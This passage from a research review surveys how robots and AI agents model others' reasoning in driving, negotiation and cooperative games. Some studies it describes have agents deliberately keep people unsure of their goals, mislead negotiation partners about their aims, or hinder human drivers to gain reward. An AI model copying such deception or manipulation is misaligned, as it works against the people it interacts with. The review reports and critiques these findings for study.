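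The value of modelling responses therefore depends on how the simulated drivers respond. The learned drivers probably resemble real ones more closely, so the lane-change result is encouraging. But it comes from only 30 scenes, and two scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score would be enough to produce the whole difference.

Further rounds of best response after the first helped BIBeR only a little. In random scenes with rule-based traffic, it scored 89.9 after one round, 90.4 after two and 90.9 after ten. Before the first round, it weighted every candidate equally, chose a very cautious path and scored 61.9, so the jump to 89.9 includes the effect of ranking its own paths at all. Checking whether drivers were responding as the game predicted made BIBeR less likely to come close to a collision, especially in lane changes.

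*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes HUGSIM as a simulator that rebuilds real scenes in three dimensions and lets the surrounding vehicles react to the planner. The planner DrivoR nearly matches human drivers on NAVSIM, where traffic is replayed, but with no further training it completed only half of its route on average in HUGSIM. The other vehicles' reactions aren't the only possible cause, because the scenes and camera images were also new to DrivoR.

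### Persuading a simulated driver

He and colleagues designed a planner to persuade a driver who intends to go first to yield to the robot. They tested it at a simulated intersection, with 1,000 runs for each condition. When the robot used an ordinary leader-follower model and the driver started as leader, the robot never went first. With the persuasive planner, it went first in 87.8% of runs. There were no collisions with either planner.

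The result depends heavily on what the planner assumes about the driver. In this model, if the driver sees that her role clashes with the robot's, she switches roles with some probability.

| Driver starts as | Her true chance of switching | Chance the planner assumes | Robot goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
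| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch hurt the robot's performance only slightly, but underestimating it by 0.05 removed the effect. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the planner's 2% limit on the risk of a collision. The result in the last row is more surprising, because a driver who starts as a follower already means to yield. The ordinary model went first against her in 97.9% of runs, but the more sophisticated planner almost never went first when its assumption was wrong.

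The simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the planner used to predict the driver's behavior. The experiment therefore shows that the planner can persuade people if they behave like the model, but it doesn't test whether they do. He and colleagues leave for future work both tests with people and comparisons with planners that don't try to persuade.

### People who learn the robot's habits

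*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier Stackelberg planners with influencing people in the short term. One of these, the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues, made a car nudge into a driver's lane so that she would yield. These planners assume that a person will always respond to the same move in the same way. The 2022 paper tests that assumption, and *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tests and adds new ones.

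The first tests involved 45 online participants and 10 people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met a simulated robot car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The robot treated every meeting as a new Stackelberg game in which it moved first. Online participants watched the start of each meeting and chose whether to yield or try to pass. For the drivers, the researchers measured how far they got. All participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

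The robot got people to yield at first, but the effect faded. Online participants passed it significantly more often in the last meeting than in the first on the highway and at the intersection. They rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The drivers got significantly further by the last meeting in all three settings. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so better car control is unlikely to explain the change. Ten drivers is a small sample, but the online results also suggest that the robot's influence fades. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues (2019), which Sagheb and colleagues cite, robots also quickly lost their influence over people in a simple repeated driving task.

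The robot's reward in this experiment was the negative of the person's speed, with a penalty for collisions. It gained only by slowing people down, so they had good reason to find a way round it. In the merging game, by contrast, a driver who has learned that the robot will merge still does best by yielding. Influence should last longer in cases like this, where understanding the robot doesn't change the driver's best response. The experiment shows that people stop giving way when they discover that they don't have to, but it doesn't show that they would stop cooperating with a robot whose plan also suits them.

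### Planning for adaptation

Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that expects people to change. It uses three equations, in which s is the state of the road and a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human:

a_H = π(s, z)

z' = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ' = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here z is the person's current strategy, such as a tendency to yield, and φ is how she revises that strategy, which can also change. Primes mark the values at the next step. The robot can observe s but not z or φ, so it keeps a belief about both and updates it from what she does. This makes the problem a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. When the robot considers cutting in, it can weigh the time it would save now against the chance that she will be more aggressive next time. The Stackelberg planner is a special case that leaves out the last two equations.

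Solving the full problem is slow, so they first tested a shortcut with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. In this version φ is the person's belief about what the drone wants, so the drone holds a second-order belief. It maximises

R + λ H(φ')

R is the drone's ordinary reward, and H is the entropy of the person's belief after the next step. The drone is therefore rewarded for keeping people unsure of its goals, which is the opposite of legible motion. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was very close.

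Each person met this unpredictable drone 25 times and a Stackelberg drone 25 times. The Stackelberg drone always gave way at the same distance and spent significantly more time backing up than the unpredictable one. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore stronger evidence that an unpredictable drone has more influence, and weaker evidence that its influence lasts longer.

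The final study tested the full planner with 20 people in the driving simulator. They met three robot cars 30 times each on a highway and 30 times each at an intersection. One car used the full planner, one used the Stackelberg planner, and one used the Stackelberg planner with random noise added to its actions. All three influenced people at first. By the end, people had learned to get around the Stackelberg and noisy cars, but the car with the full planner still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. The noisy car's loss of influence suggests that randomness alone did not preserve the full planner's influence.

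At the intersection, people also had fewer collisions with the new planner than with either of the others. This improvement in coordination with real people came from modelling how they adapt. On the highway, the new planner had about as many collisions as the noisy car. In both settings, participants made less progress with the new planner, found it harder to predict, and felt that they had to change their driving more. The robot was again rewarded for slowing them down, so its higher reward came largely from hindering them. The statistical tests also counted individual trials, all of which came from only 20 people, most of them young men.

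A fairer test of coordination would give the same planner a goal it partly shares with the driver, such as getting both cars through the merge quickly. If it still beat the Stackelberg planner after 30 meetings, and people also got through faster, modelling how they adapt would have helped both sides.

### What a road test would need

Rahmani and colleagues note that automated cars now operate on public roads, which makes a direct test possible. An operator could randomly switch the model of other drivers' responses on or off for each trip, leave the rest of the software unchanged, and compare how long merges took, how often other drivers braked hard, and how often the cars nearly collided. A fleet's overall crash rate cannot isolate the model's effect, because it also reflects the fleet's sensors, routes and speed limits. A company's statement that its software predicts how others will react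 is not enough either, unless the company also discloses what happens without that prediction.

The field studies described earlier show how people treat automated cars, but not whether a car does better by modelling that treatment.

A road test would also have to run long enough for local drivers to adapt, and they may adapt differently than people do in a simulator. In Sagheb and colleagues' study, participants met one robot dozens of times in a single session. A commuter may meet a given robot car only once, but if the whole fleet runs the same software, what she learns from one car applies to all of them. An operator that tests a more assertive planner on a few cars for a week could therefore see an effect that disappears once the whole fleet uses it and drivers adapt.

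## Evidence from negotiation

The robot cars in the last driving study gained mainly by making people slow down. In a negotiation, both sides can gain by trading things they value differently. Negotiation therefore offers two separate measures of whether modelling the other side helps: how much value the pair create together, and how much of it each side gets.

Researchers have tested two kinds of negotiating agent. Older programs represent their beliefs about their partner explicitly and use those beliefs to calculate their best offer. Language models bargain in ordinary conversation, and their design does not guarantee that their offers will follow from their inferences about the partner.

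### Bargaining over coloured chips

In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had programs play a two-player version of Colored Trails, a board game for studying bargaining. Both players start in the centre of a five-by-five board whose tiles come in five colours. Each has four coloured chips and a secret goal tile three or four steps away. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of the same colour. Each step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip is worth 50.

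Before moving, the players take turns proposing a new division of their eight chips. The player who receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or end the negotiation. Every offer lowers both players' scores by one point.

In one example, player i has two grey chips, one black chip and one chip of another colour, and its goal is three steps away. The player can take two steps and keep the grey chips, for a score of 300. With one white chip, it could reach its goal. Player j has three white chips and one grey chip.

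| Offer from i to j | i's score if j accepts |
|---|---|
| One grey chip for two white | 900 |
| Two grey chips for one white | 800 |
| Two grey chips and the black one for two white | 800 |

The levels follow Xie and colleagues' numbering, so a ToM0 agent learns from past play without considering what its partner wants. It estimates b(O), the probability that j will accept offer O, from how often partners accepted offers that moved the same number of chips each way. It then picks the offer with the highest value of

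EV(O) = b(O) π(O) + (1 - b(O)) π(no deal)

where π is i's score. The first offer in the table would gain i 600 points and the second 500, so a ToM0 agent prefers the first only if j is at least five-sixths as likely to accept it.

Suppose j now offers its grey chip for i's black one. The ToM0 agent lowers b for any offer that would leave j with fewer chips of some colour than j just asked for. It multiplies b by 1 - λ for each such colour, where λ is its learning speed. If λ is 0.2, b falls by 36% for the second offer, which would leave j short of both white and black chips, and by 20% for the third. The agent becomes more willing to give up its black chip without knowing why j might want it.

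A ToM1 agent considers what each offer would be worth to j under each of the 12 possible goal tiles. If j's goal is the bottom-left corner, the second offer gains j 50 points and the third gains it 200. The third is at least as good for j under almost every other goal, so the agent expects j to prefer it. The agent also uses j's offers to infer its goal. If j were heading for the bottom-left corner, swapping its grey chip for the black one would gain it 50 points, when it could have gained 150 by giving up a white chip instead. If j were heading for the bottom-right corner, the swap would gain it 600. The agent concludes that the bottom-right corner is much more likely.

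A ToM2 agent expects j to read its offers in the same way, so it also chooses them for what they reveal. A ToM1 partner could rule out five of the 12 tiles as i's goal after one possible offer, but only two after another. The agent makes the more revealing offer if it expects j to respond with a trade that suits them both. It can also mislead j about its goal if that looks more profitable.

None of these agents knows its partner's level. An agent of order k therefore combines its predictions:

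EV_k(O) = (1 - c_k) EV_(k-1)(O) + c_k × (value of O predicted by k-th-order reasoning)

The weight c_k rises when k-th-order reasoning explains the partner's offers well, so a ToM2 agent can fall back on simpler reasoning.

### What each order was worth

De Weerd and colleagues paired agents of different orders and learning speeds for runs of 1,000 negotiations, each on a new board. A slow learner bargains stubbornly because rejection does little to change its offers.

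| Pair | Who gets more | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Two ToM0 agents | The slower learner | Over 400 points at best, but talks fail if neither learns at all |
| ToM0 and ToM1 | ToM0, if it doesn't learn | Talks no longer fail, but the total is no higher than two ToM0 agents can reach |
| Two ToM1 agents | Generally the slower learner | Highest when both learn fast, though each gains by learning more slowly |
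| ToM0 and ToM2 | As for ToM0 and ToM1 | As for ToM0 and ToM1 |
| ToM1 and ToM2 | Usually ToM2 | Depends mostly on how fast the ToM1 agent learns |
| Two ToM2 agents | Neither, by much | Highest at the learning speed that is also best for each agent, but below the best ToM0 pair |

First-order reasoning prevented failed negotiations, but the partner got most of the benefit, because a ToM1 agent gives way to a stubborn ToM0 partner to get a small gain instead of none. Second-order reasoning benefited the agent using it when the partner was ToM1, even when the agent's model of that partner was inaccurate. Each agent assumes that its partner learns at the same speed as it does, which is usually false.

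The simulations gave no evidence that theory of mind directly raises the joint score. ToM2 agents often open with an offer they expect the partner to reject, hoping for a counteroffer they can accept, and both sides lose points because the negotiation takes longer. Pairs of ToM2 agents do have the advantage of stability, because their individual and joint interests do not conflict. ToM0 and ToM1 agents face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by being more stubborn but both lose if both are more stubborn.

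### When the setting is hard to predict

The benefit also depends on how predictable the setting is, as de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022). In this version, two bidders compete to trade with a third player. They simultaneously make one offer each, and the third player accepts the one that benefits her more, if either benefits her. All three players can see each other's goals.

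When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a ToM0 bidder gained about 15 points per game after 1,000 practice games. Against a ToM0 rival, a ToM1 bidder gained 16.8 points. Second- and third-order reasoning helped only against rivals that used theory of mind, and fourth-order reasoning did not help at all. When the board, chips and goals all changed every game, ToM0 bidders gained nothing, but bidders that reasoned about goals could still work out what the others would do.

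Part of this contrast comes from how the ToM0 agent learns. In the 2022 study, it keeps a separate record for each board, so it starts a new board with no experience and believes that the third player will accept anything. The ToM0 agents in the earlier study also met a new board every time, but they grouped offers by the number of chips exchanged and bargained quite well. Unpredictability therefore makes theory of mind more valuable mainly when simple learners cannot apply what they learned in one game to the next.

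Competition also gave the gains from deeper reasoning to the third player. On the unchanging board, two ToM0 bidders gained 15.0 points each and the third player gained 21.4. Two ToM2 bidders gained 14.4 each and the third player gained 28.1. The total gain rose from 51.4 points to 56.9, but the bidders did slightly worse because they had to outbid each other.

### People against the programs

In the 2015 study, de Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play the two-player game against their programs. Each student played eight games against each of three partners: ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2. The students knew they would face different partners, but not that the partners reasoned at different depths. A ToM3 program used the students' offers to estimate which order of reasoning the offers most resembled.

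With every partner, the students' offers resembled first- and second-order reasoning more than zero-order (ToM0) learning. They resembled second-order reasoning significantly more when the partner was a second-order (ToM2) agent. The students adjusted within a few games, whereas people in earlier experiments had usually been slow to adapt to an opponent that reasoned about them.

On average, the students scored 60 points more than the ToM0 agent, 50 points less than the ToM1 agent, and about the same as the ToM2 agent. Their deals with the ToM2 agent tended to come closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that neither side can improve on without making the other worse off.

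Each partner had its own eight boards, however, so the boards may account for some of these differences. The offers are also only indirect evidence of what the students were thinking. ToM2 agents open with less generous offers than the others, and a student who simply answered a tough offer with another could have looked more like a ToM2 agent. The experiment is good evidence that people bargain differently with a partner that reasons more deeply, but weaker evidence that they do so by reasoning about its beliefs. The programs traded chips without talking, so the results may not apply to people who negotiate with a language model.

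### Telling a language model what its partner wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with each other. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and each had private priorities. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for every concession. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

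| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the sellers. Qwen sellers' scores fell by 0.044, which could be chance, and scores fell by 0.016 when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. But these scores cover only completed deals, and informed Qwen sellers failed to reach a deal more often. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the sellers' average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyers' average barely changes.

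By halfway through a negotiation, the informed buyer models identified the seller's top priorities in their written reasoning with over 70% accuracy. This mostly shows that they used the list in the prompt, since they had little left to infer.

The problem was in the offers, where an agent that conceded something it believed its partner wanted usually gained nothing on its own top priorities in the same turn. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

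Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable on its own, but the seller's undid the buyer's.

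The instructions may have contributed to the weak bargaining, since they told both agents that making a deal was important and later urged them to converge. Still, when both agents had the information, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 and their deals came closer to the Pareto frontier.

### Working out the partner's priorities

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues, in which language models had to infer their partner's priorities from the conversation. The researchers had set both sides' preferences, so they could calculate the value of every possible deal. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome.

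The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%, so negotiating did only slightly better. On the issue where their interests coincided, the agents missed the best outcome in 76.6% of deals, about as often as a random choice would have. People often make this mistake too, because they assume the other side's interests conflict with their own.

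After each negotiation, a language model read the transcript from one side's position and named the other side's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that success came from projecting its own preferences onto the partner. On the same transcripts, the model was right 66.6% of the time when the researchers gave it private preferences that matched the partner's, and 51.6% when they gave it very different ones. A model that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answer in both cases.

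The model did better on a second-order question. When asked what its partner believed the model's top priority was, it matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though those stated beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But the same model answered for both sides, so it was partly predicting its own reading of the same transcript, which makes 72.5% a poor measure of how well an agent would model a different mind.

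Pairs that modeled their partners more accurately reached only slightly better deals. The more accurate half of the pairs lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the less accurate half.

### Predicting the next move

A buyer who wants a lower price might accept the current one, make a counteroffer or leave, so knowing what someone wants is not enough to predict what they will do. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well a small model with 4 billion parameters could infer what its partner wanted and predict what its partner would do. Their template required the model to state what its partner wanted, choose a move and predict the partner's response.

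| Version of the small model | Average score in four negotiation games |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.454 |
| Untrained, with the template | 0.353 |
| Trained on GPT-5.2's moves | 0.500 |
| Trained on GPT-5.2's moves and completed templates | 0.546 |

The model performed worse with the template until it was trained on examples of how to use it. This training raised its accuracy at predicting the partner's next move by about 30 percentage points, from roughly 54%. Its accuracy at inferring preferences rose much less, from 62% to between 63% and 71%. Across the trained versions, those that predicted moves better also negotiated better, while accuracy at inferring preferences made little difference to negotiation.

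This fits the definition of a best response, but accuracy about preferences varied so little between versions that any effect on the results would have been hard to detect. The training could also have improved prediction and bargaining separately.

Hua and colleagues also improved results with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for the final deal and never for what it wrote about its partner. Specialist versions trained this way averaged 0.584 in the same four games as the template, although the one for the price-haggling game had first been trained on examples. In that game, the untrained buyer opened below its own target price only 3% of the time and mentioned the target, which was meant to be secret, in over half its messages. The trained buyer opened below the target 78% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better bargaining habits, which don't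 require a detailed model of the partner.

### Why the results differ

De Weerd and colleagues' agents always act on their beliefs about a partner's goal, because they use those beliefs to calculate the value of each offer and then make the offer with the highest value. A language model writes an assessment of its partner and then writes an offer, which may not be the best one given that assessment. The simulations therefore show how much an agent gains from modelling its partner when it consistently acts on that model, while the language-model studies test whether particular systems do so.

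The older programs also use beliefs about goals to predict behaviour. A ToM1 agent puts itself in its partner's position and calculates which offers the partner would accept and what counteroffers the partner would make. Cosentino and colleagues' sellers received only a list of priorities and had to work out themselves how the buyer would respond.

The studies mostly tested different orders of reasoning, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the simulations, knowing the partner's goals did not give a ToM1 agent the larger share either. The advantage appeared at the second order, when an agent considered what its own offers revealed. The car-sale experiment did not test that ability, because it gave sellers no information about what buyers believed about them.

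The weak bargaining may also be specific to the models tested. In the simple games described earlier, newer models had a smaller gap between belief and action. As the buyer in one of Hua and colleagues' price games, GPT-5.2 captured 73% of the available surplus, and the newer GPT-5.5 captured 98.5%.

Another approach is to have a separate program track the beliefs. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1 agents negotiate over a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. In the main version, the language model turned each agent's statements into simple claims about its preferences. A program then used Bayes' rule to update its estimates of those preferences from the claims and the agent's offers.

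| How all six agents estimated preferences | Runs with full agreement |
|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% |
| The language model estimated them directly | 32% |
| Bayesian updating from offers alone | 56% |
| Bayesian updating from offers and statements | 62% |

Accuracy alone does not explain these results. For the lead negotiator, the only one whose estimates the researchers checked, the language model's direct estimates had an average squared error of 163, almost as low as the 159 for the full Bayesian method. Updating from offers alone had a larger error, 189, but led to far more agreements than the direct estimates did. One possible reason is that the Bayesian estimates changed more consistently from round to round, giving the agents a steadier basis for their proposals, but the experiment did not test this. The method assumes that everyone describes their preferences honestly,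 so an agent that lied about its priorities could distort the others' estimates.

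## Evidence from cooperative and competitive games

A poor deal in a negotiation may come from misunderstanding or from hard bargaining. Games can separate these two causes. In a fully cooperative game, all players get the same score, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate.

### Hanabi and private conventions

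Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers often use to study coordination. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses a token. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard or completed stack. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

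Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If two partners name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this card". A player who gives such a hint relies on a second-order belief, since she has to judge how her partner will interpret it.

Programs usually learn the game by self-play, which means training with copies of themselves. They can settle on any code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. Agents from a second training run may settle on a different code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that one set of self-trained agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Playing well with a partner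 not seen in training is called zero-shot coordination.

A smaller game illustrates the problem. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit for 1 point. Bob can quit for half a point. Pairs trained together use the light as a code and earn 10. But about half of the training runs choose the opposite code, so pairs from different runs lose 10 about as often as they win 10. Removing the barrier earns only 5, but it works with any sensible partner.

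### Building conventions from a shared level 0

If every training run starts from the same level-0 player and builds each higher level in the same way, separate runs should end up with compatible conventions. Cui, Hu and colleagues tested this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), using five levels above a level-0 player that makes random legal moves. A random player's hints reveal nothing beyond their literal content, so a level-1 agent has no private convention to learn from them.

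Agents trained one level at a time coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners. Level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 partners they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 partners from other runs. They lost all three lives in about 20% of games with the unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with their own. Each level had learned the quirks of a partner that never changed. When Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once, the scores were 23.47 with training partners and 23.16 with partners from other runs. Each agent's partner now changed throughout training, so its quirks were less useful as signals.

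When agents from separate training runs played together, those trained with a cognitive hierarchy's mixture of lower levels scored slightly lower than those trained with level-k (21.42 against 22.14), the reverse of the result in the merging game. Cui and colleagues suggest that low-level partners made hints less reliable, which discouraged the agents from hinting.

Level-k reasoning has another weakness in cooperative games. A level-1 agent expects its partner to go on playing at random, so it sees little point in helping. In the pet game, a level-1 Alice quits, because a random Bob would waste the information she paid for. Hu and colleagues' method, off-belief learning, avoids this by treating the past and the future differently. The agent assumes that everyone has followed a fixed strategy π0 so far and will follow the new strategy, π1, from now on. After observing history h, it values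 action a at

Q(a | h) = Σ P(s | h, π0) P(s' | s, a) [r(s, a) + V(s')]

The sum runs over the possible current states s, including the hidden cards, and the possible next states s'. P(s | h, π0) is the probability of s if everyone had followed π0, r is the immediate reward, and V(s') is the value of the next state if everyone follows π1. A player following π1 favours the actions with the highest Q.

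If π0 is random, a "green" hint means only that the card is green. But the agent expects its partner to use that fact sensibly, so hints are worth giving. In the pet game, Alice removes the barrier and the pair earns 5. In Hanabi, level-1 off-belief agents score 20.92 when paired with copies of themselves, while Cui and colleagues' level-1 agents score about 4.

Hu and colleagues prove that every run of off-belief learning with the same π0 arrives at the same π1 if players take turns. The proof does not cover simultaneous moves. In a one-shot game like the merging game, the method reduces to self-play and could end at either of the good equilibria.

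Repeating the method with π1 in place of π0 gives a level-2 agent, which interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, the level-2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

| Training method | With a copy of itself | With agents from other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
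| Level-k, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| The same, plus a best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players, was trained to copy human moves from about 209,000 online games. Neither study tested its agents with live players. Clone Bot cannot adapt to its partner as a person might, and its own play may account for some of the lost points, since it scores only 17.46 with copies of itself in three-player games. Cui and colleagues say that their best agent scores highest with Clone Bot, but they list off-belief learning at 16.00 rather than the 16.76 that Hu and colleagues report. If the higher figure is used, the two methods are about equal.

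Most of the benefit of extra depth came from the first step beyond literal meaning, from level 1 to level 2. When paired with Clone Bot, off-belief agents scored 13.56 at level 1, 16.03 at level 2, 16.54 at level 3 and 16.76 at level 4. With another test partner, which communicates mainly through rank hints, they scored highest at level 2 (15.99) and dropped to 14.46 by level 4. Deeper agents relied more on conventions, and this partner used different ones.

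### Coding agents as partners

General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised training methods on several coordination tests. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a game and asked them to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could run a program against itself and revise it, but never saw its future partners. One test was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen and some layouts require them to work out a convention while playing. Across six layouts, the best earlier method scored between 6 and 112 when agents from separate training runs were paired, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218.

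In the card game Yokai, with nine cards and imperfect memory, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points when playing with programs from other runs. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games, and an earlier training method scored zero. Memorised solutions probably do not explain the Overcooked results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts but still beat every earlier method on them.

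The results in Hanabi were more mixed. Human players often agree on conventions before they start, so Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written set. The resulting programs beat earlier zero-shot methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but the strongest earlier methods still did better when paired with copies of themselves or with agents from other runs. A hybrid that trained by self-play but favoured the moves a coding agent's program would choose closed that gap. It also scored highest with the convention bot and with the bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from more than 100,000 human games.

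Some of the programs model how a partner will respond, and others divide the work into complementary roles. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with these parts removed, so the scores do not show how much recursive reasoning contributed. Programs may also work well together because the models that wrote them have similar defaults for how to play. Those defaults would be a kind of common level 0 that nobody had to specify.

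### Anticipating teammates during training

Level-k reasoning can also help agents that train together. In ordinary training, each agent adjusts to what its teammates were doing before the current update, although they are all changing at once. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent respond to its teammates' updated strategies instead:

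θ_i(k) = θ_i + η ∇J_i(θ_i, θ_others(k-1))

θ_i is agent i's current strategy, J_i is its expected reward, ∇J_i is the direction of change in θ_i that raises that reward fastest, and η is the step size. Level 0 is the agents' current strategies, and level 1 is the ordinary update. Every level starts from θ_i, so a higher level changes the direction of the step rather than adding steps.

Suppose two agents want to meet. After an ordinary update, each aims at the other's old destination. At level 2, each aims at the destination the other will have after an ordinary update, and at higher levels their paths get closer to a straight line towards each other. Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge if the steps are small enough.

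With two levels, the method matched or beat the alternatives on nine of 11 maps in one set of StarCraft battles. On two hard maps in another set, it was the only method to win more than 5% of the time. Two levels gave most of the benefit, and computing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of levels. All the tests were cooperative. Because the calculation requires access to the teammates' strategies, the method can train a team of robots, but a robot cannot use it to anticipate how a human driver will learn.

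### A shared kitchen with people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an agent's theory of mind with human partners. Each of the 68 participants played a burger-making game with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model. A correct burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed order lost 10. One version of the agent had a theory-of-mind module, which regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short note on the person's habits and how the agent should adjust. Each person played three games with this version and three with a version that lacked the module, and was not told which was which. The study divided participants into four groups by who could send messages, and compared each person's best scores with the two versions.

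| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score in any group, but participants agreed more strongly that "the agent understands me" when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation. Many judged this by whether the agent's actions complemented their own. Teams did best when nobody could send messages, and participants said that messaging distracted them from the work.

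The module may have been too weak to help. With a scripted partner, the average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. This gap could be chance, because each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely, though Zhang and colleagues present it as clear proof that the module works. Comparing each person's best game also hides any benefit from preventing bad games. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a better model of the person would raise scores. It does show that people can feel better understood by an agent even when the team does not do measurably better.

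### Outguessing an opponent

Wagner and colleagues argue that shallow reasoning can be enough in cooperative tasks, because partners can rely on shared norms, while competition rewards deeper reasoning. The Mod game, a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, tests the claim about competition. In the two-player version, each player chooses a number from 1 to 24 and scores a point if their number is exactly one above the other player's, with 1 counting as one above 24. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random.

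Suppose you last chose 10, your opponent last chose 15, and both of you treat the last move as the best guide to the next. At each order of theory of mind, you choose as follows:

| Order | What you expect of her | Your choice |
|---|---|---|
| ToM0 | She repeats 15 | 16 |
| ToM1 | She expects you to repeat 10, so she plays 11 | 12 |
| ToM2 | She expects you to play 16, so she plays 17 | 18 |
| ToM3 | She expects you to play 12, so she plays 13 | 14 |

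As in Colored Trails, a higher-order agent in the Mod game can fall back on simpler predictions when they work better. *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* (Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge) reports that earlier simulations of the game showed large gains from first- and second-order reasoning and almost none from higher orders.

Sixteen students also played 40 rounds against each of several programs. They knew which order each program used, except for one program that switched randomly between orders. The table gives the median number of wins in a block of 20 rounds, where chance would give less than one.

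| Program | Student's wins | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|
| ToM1 | 16 | 0 |
| ToM2 | 5 | 3 |
| ToM3 | 3 | 2 |
| Random order | 1 | 1 |

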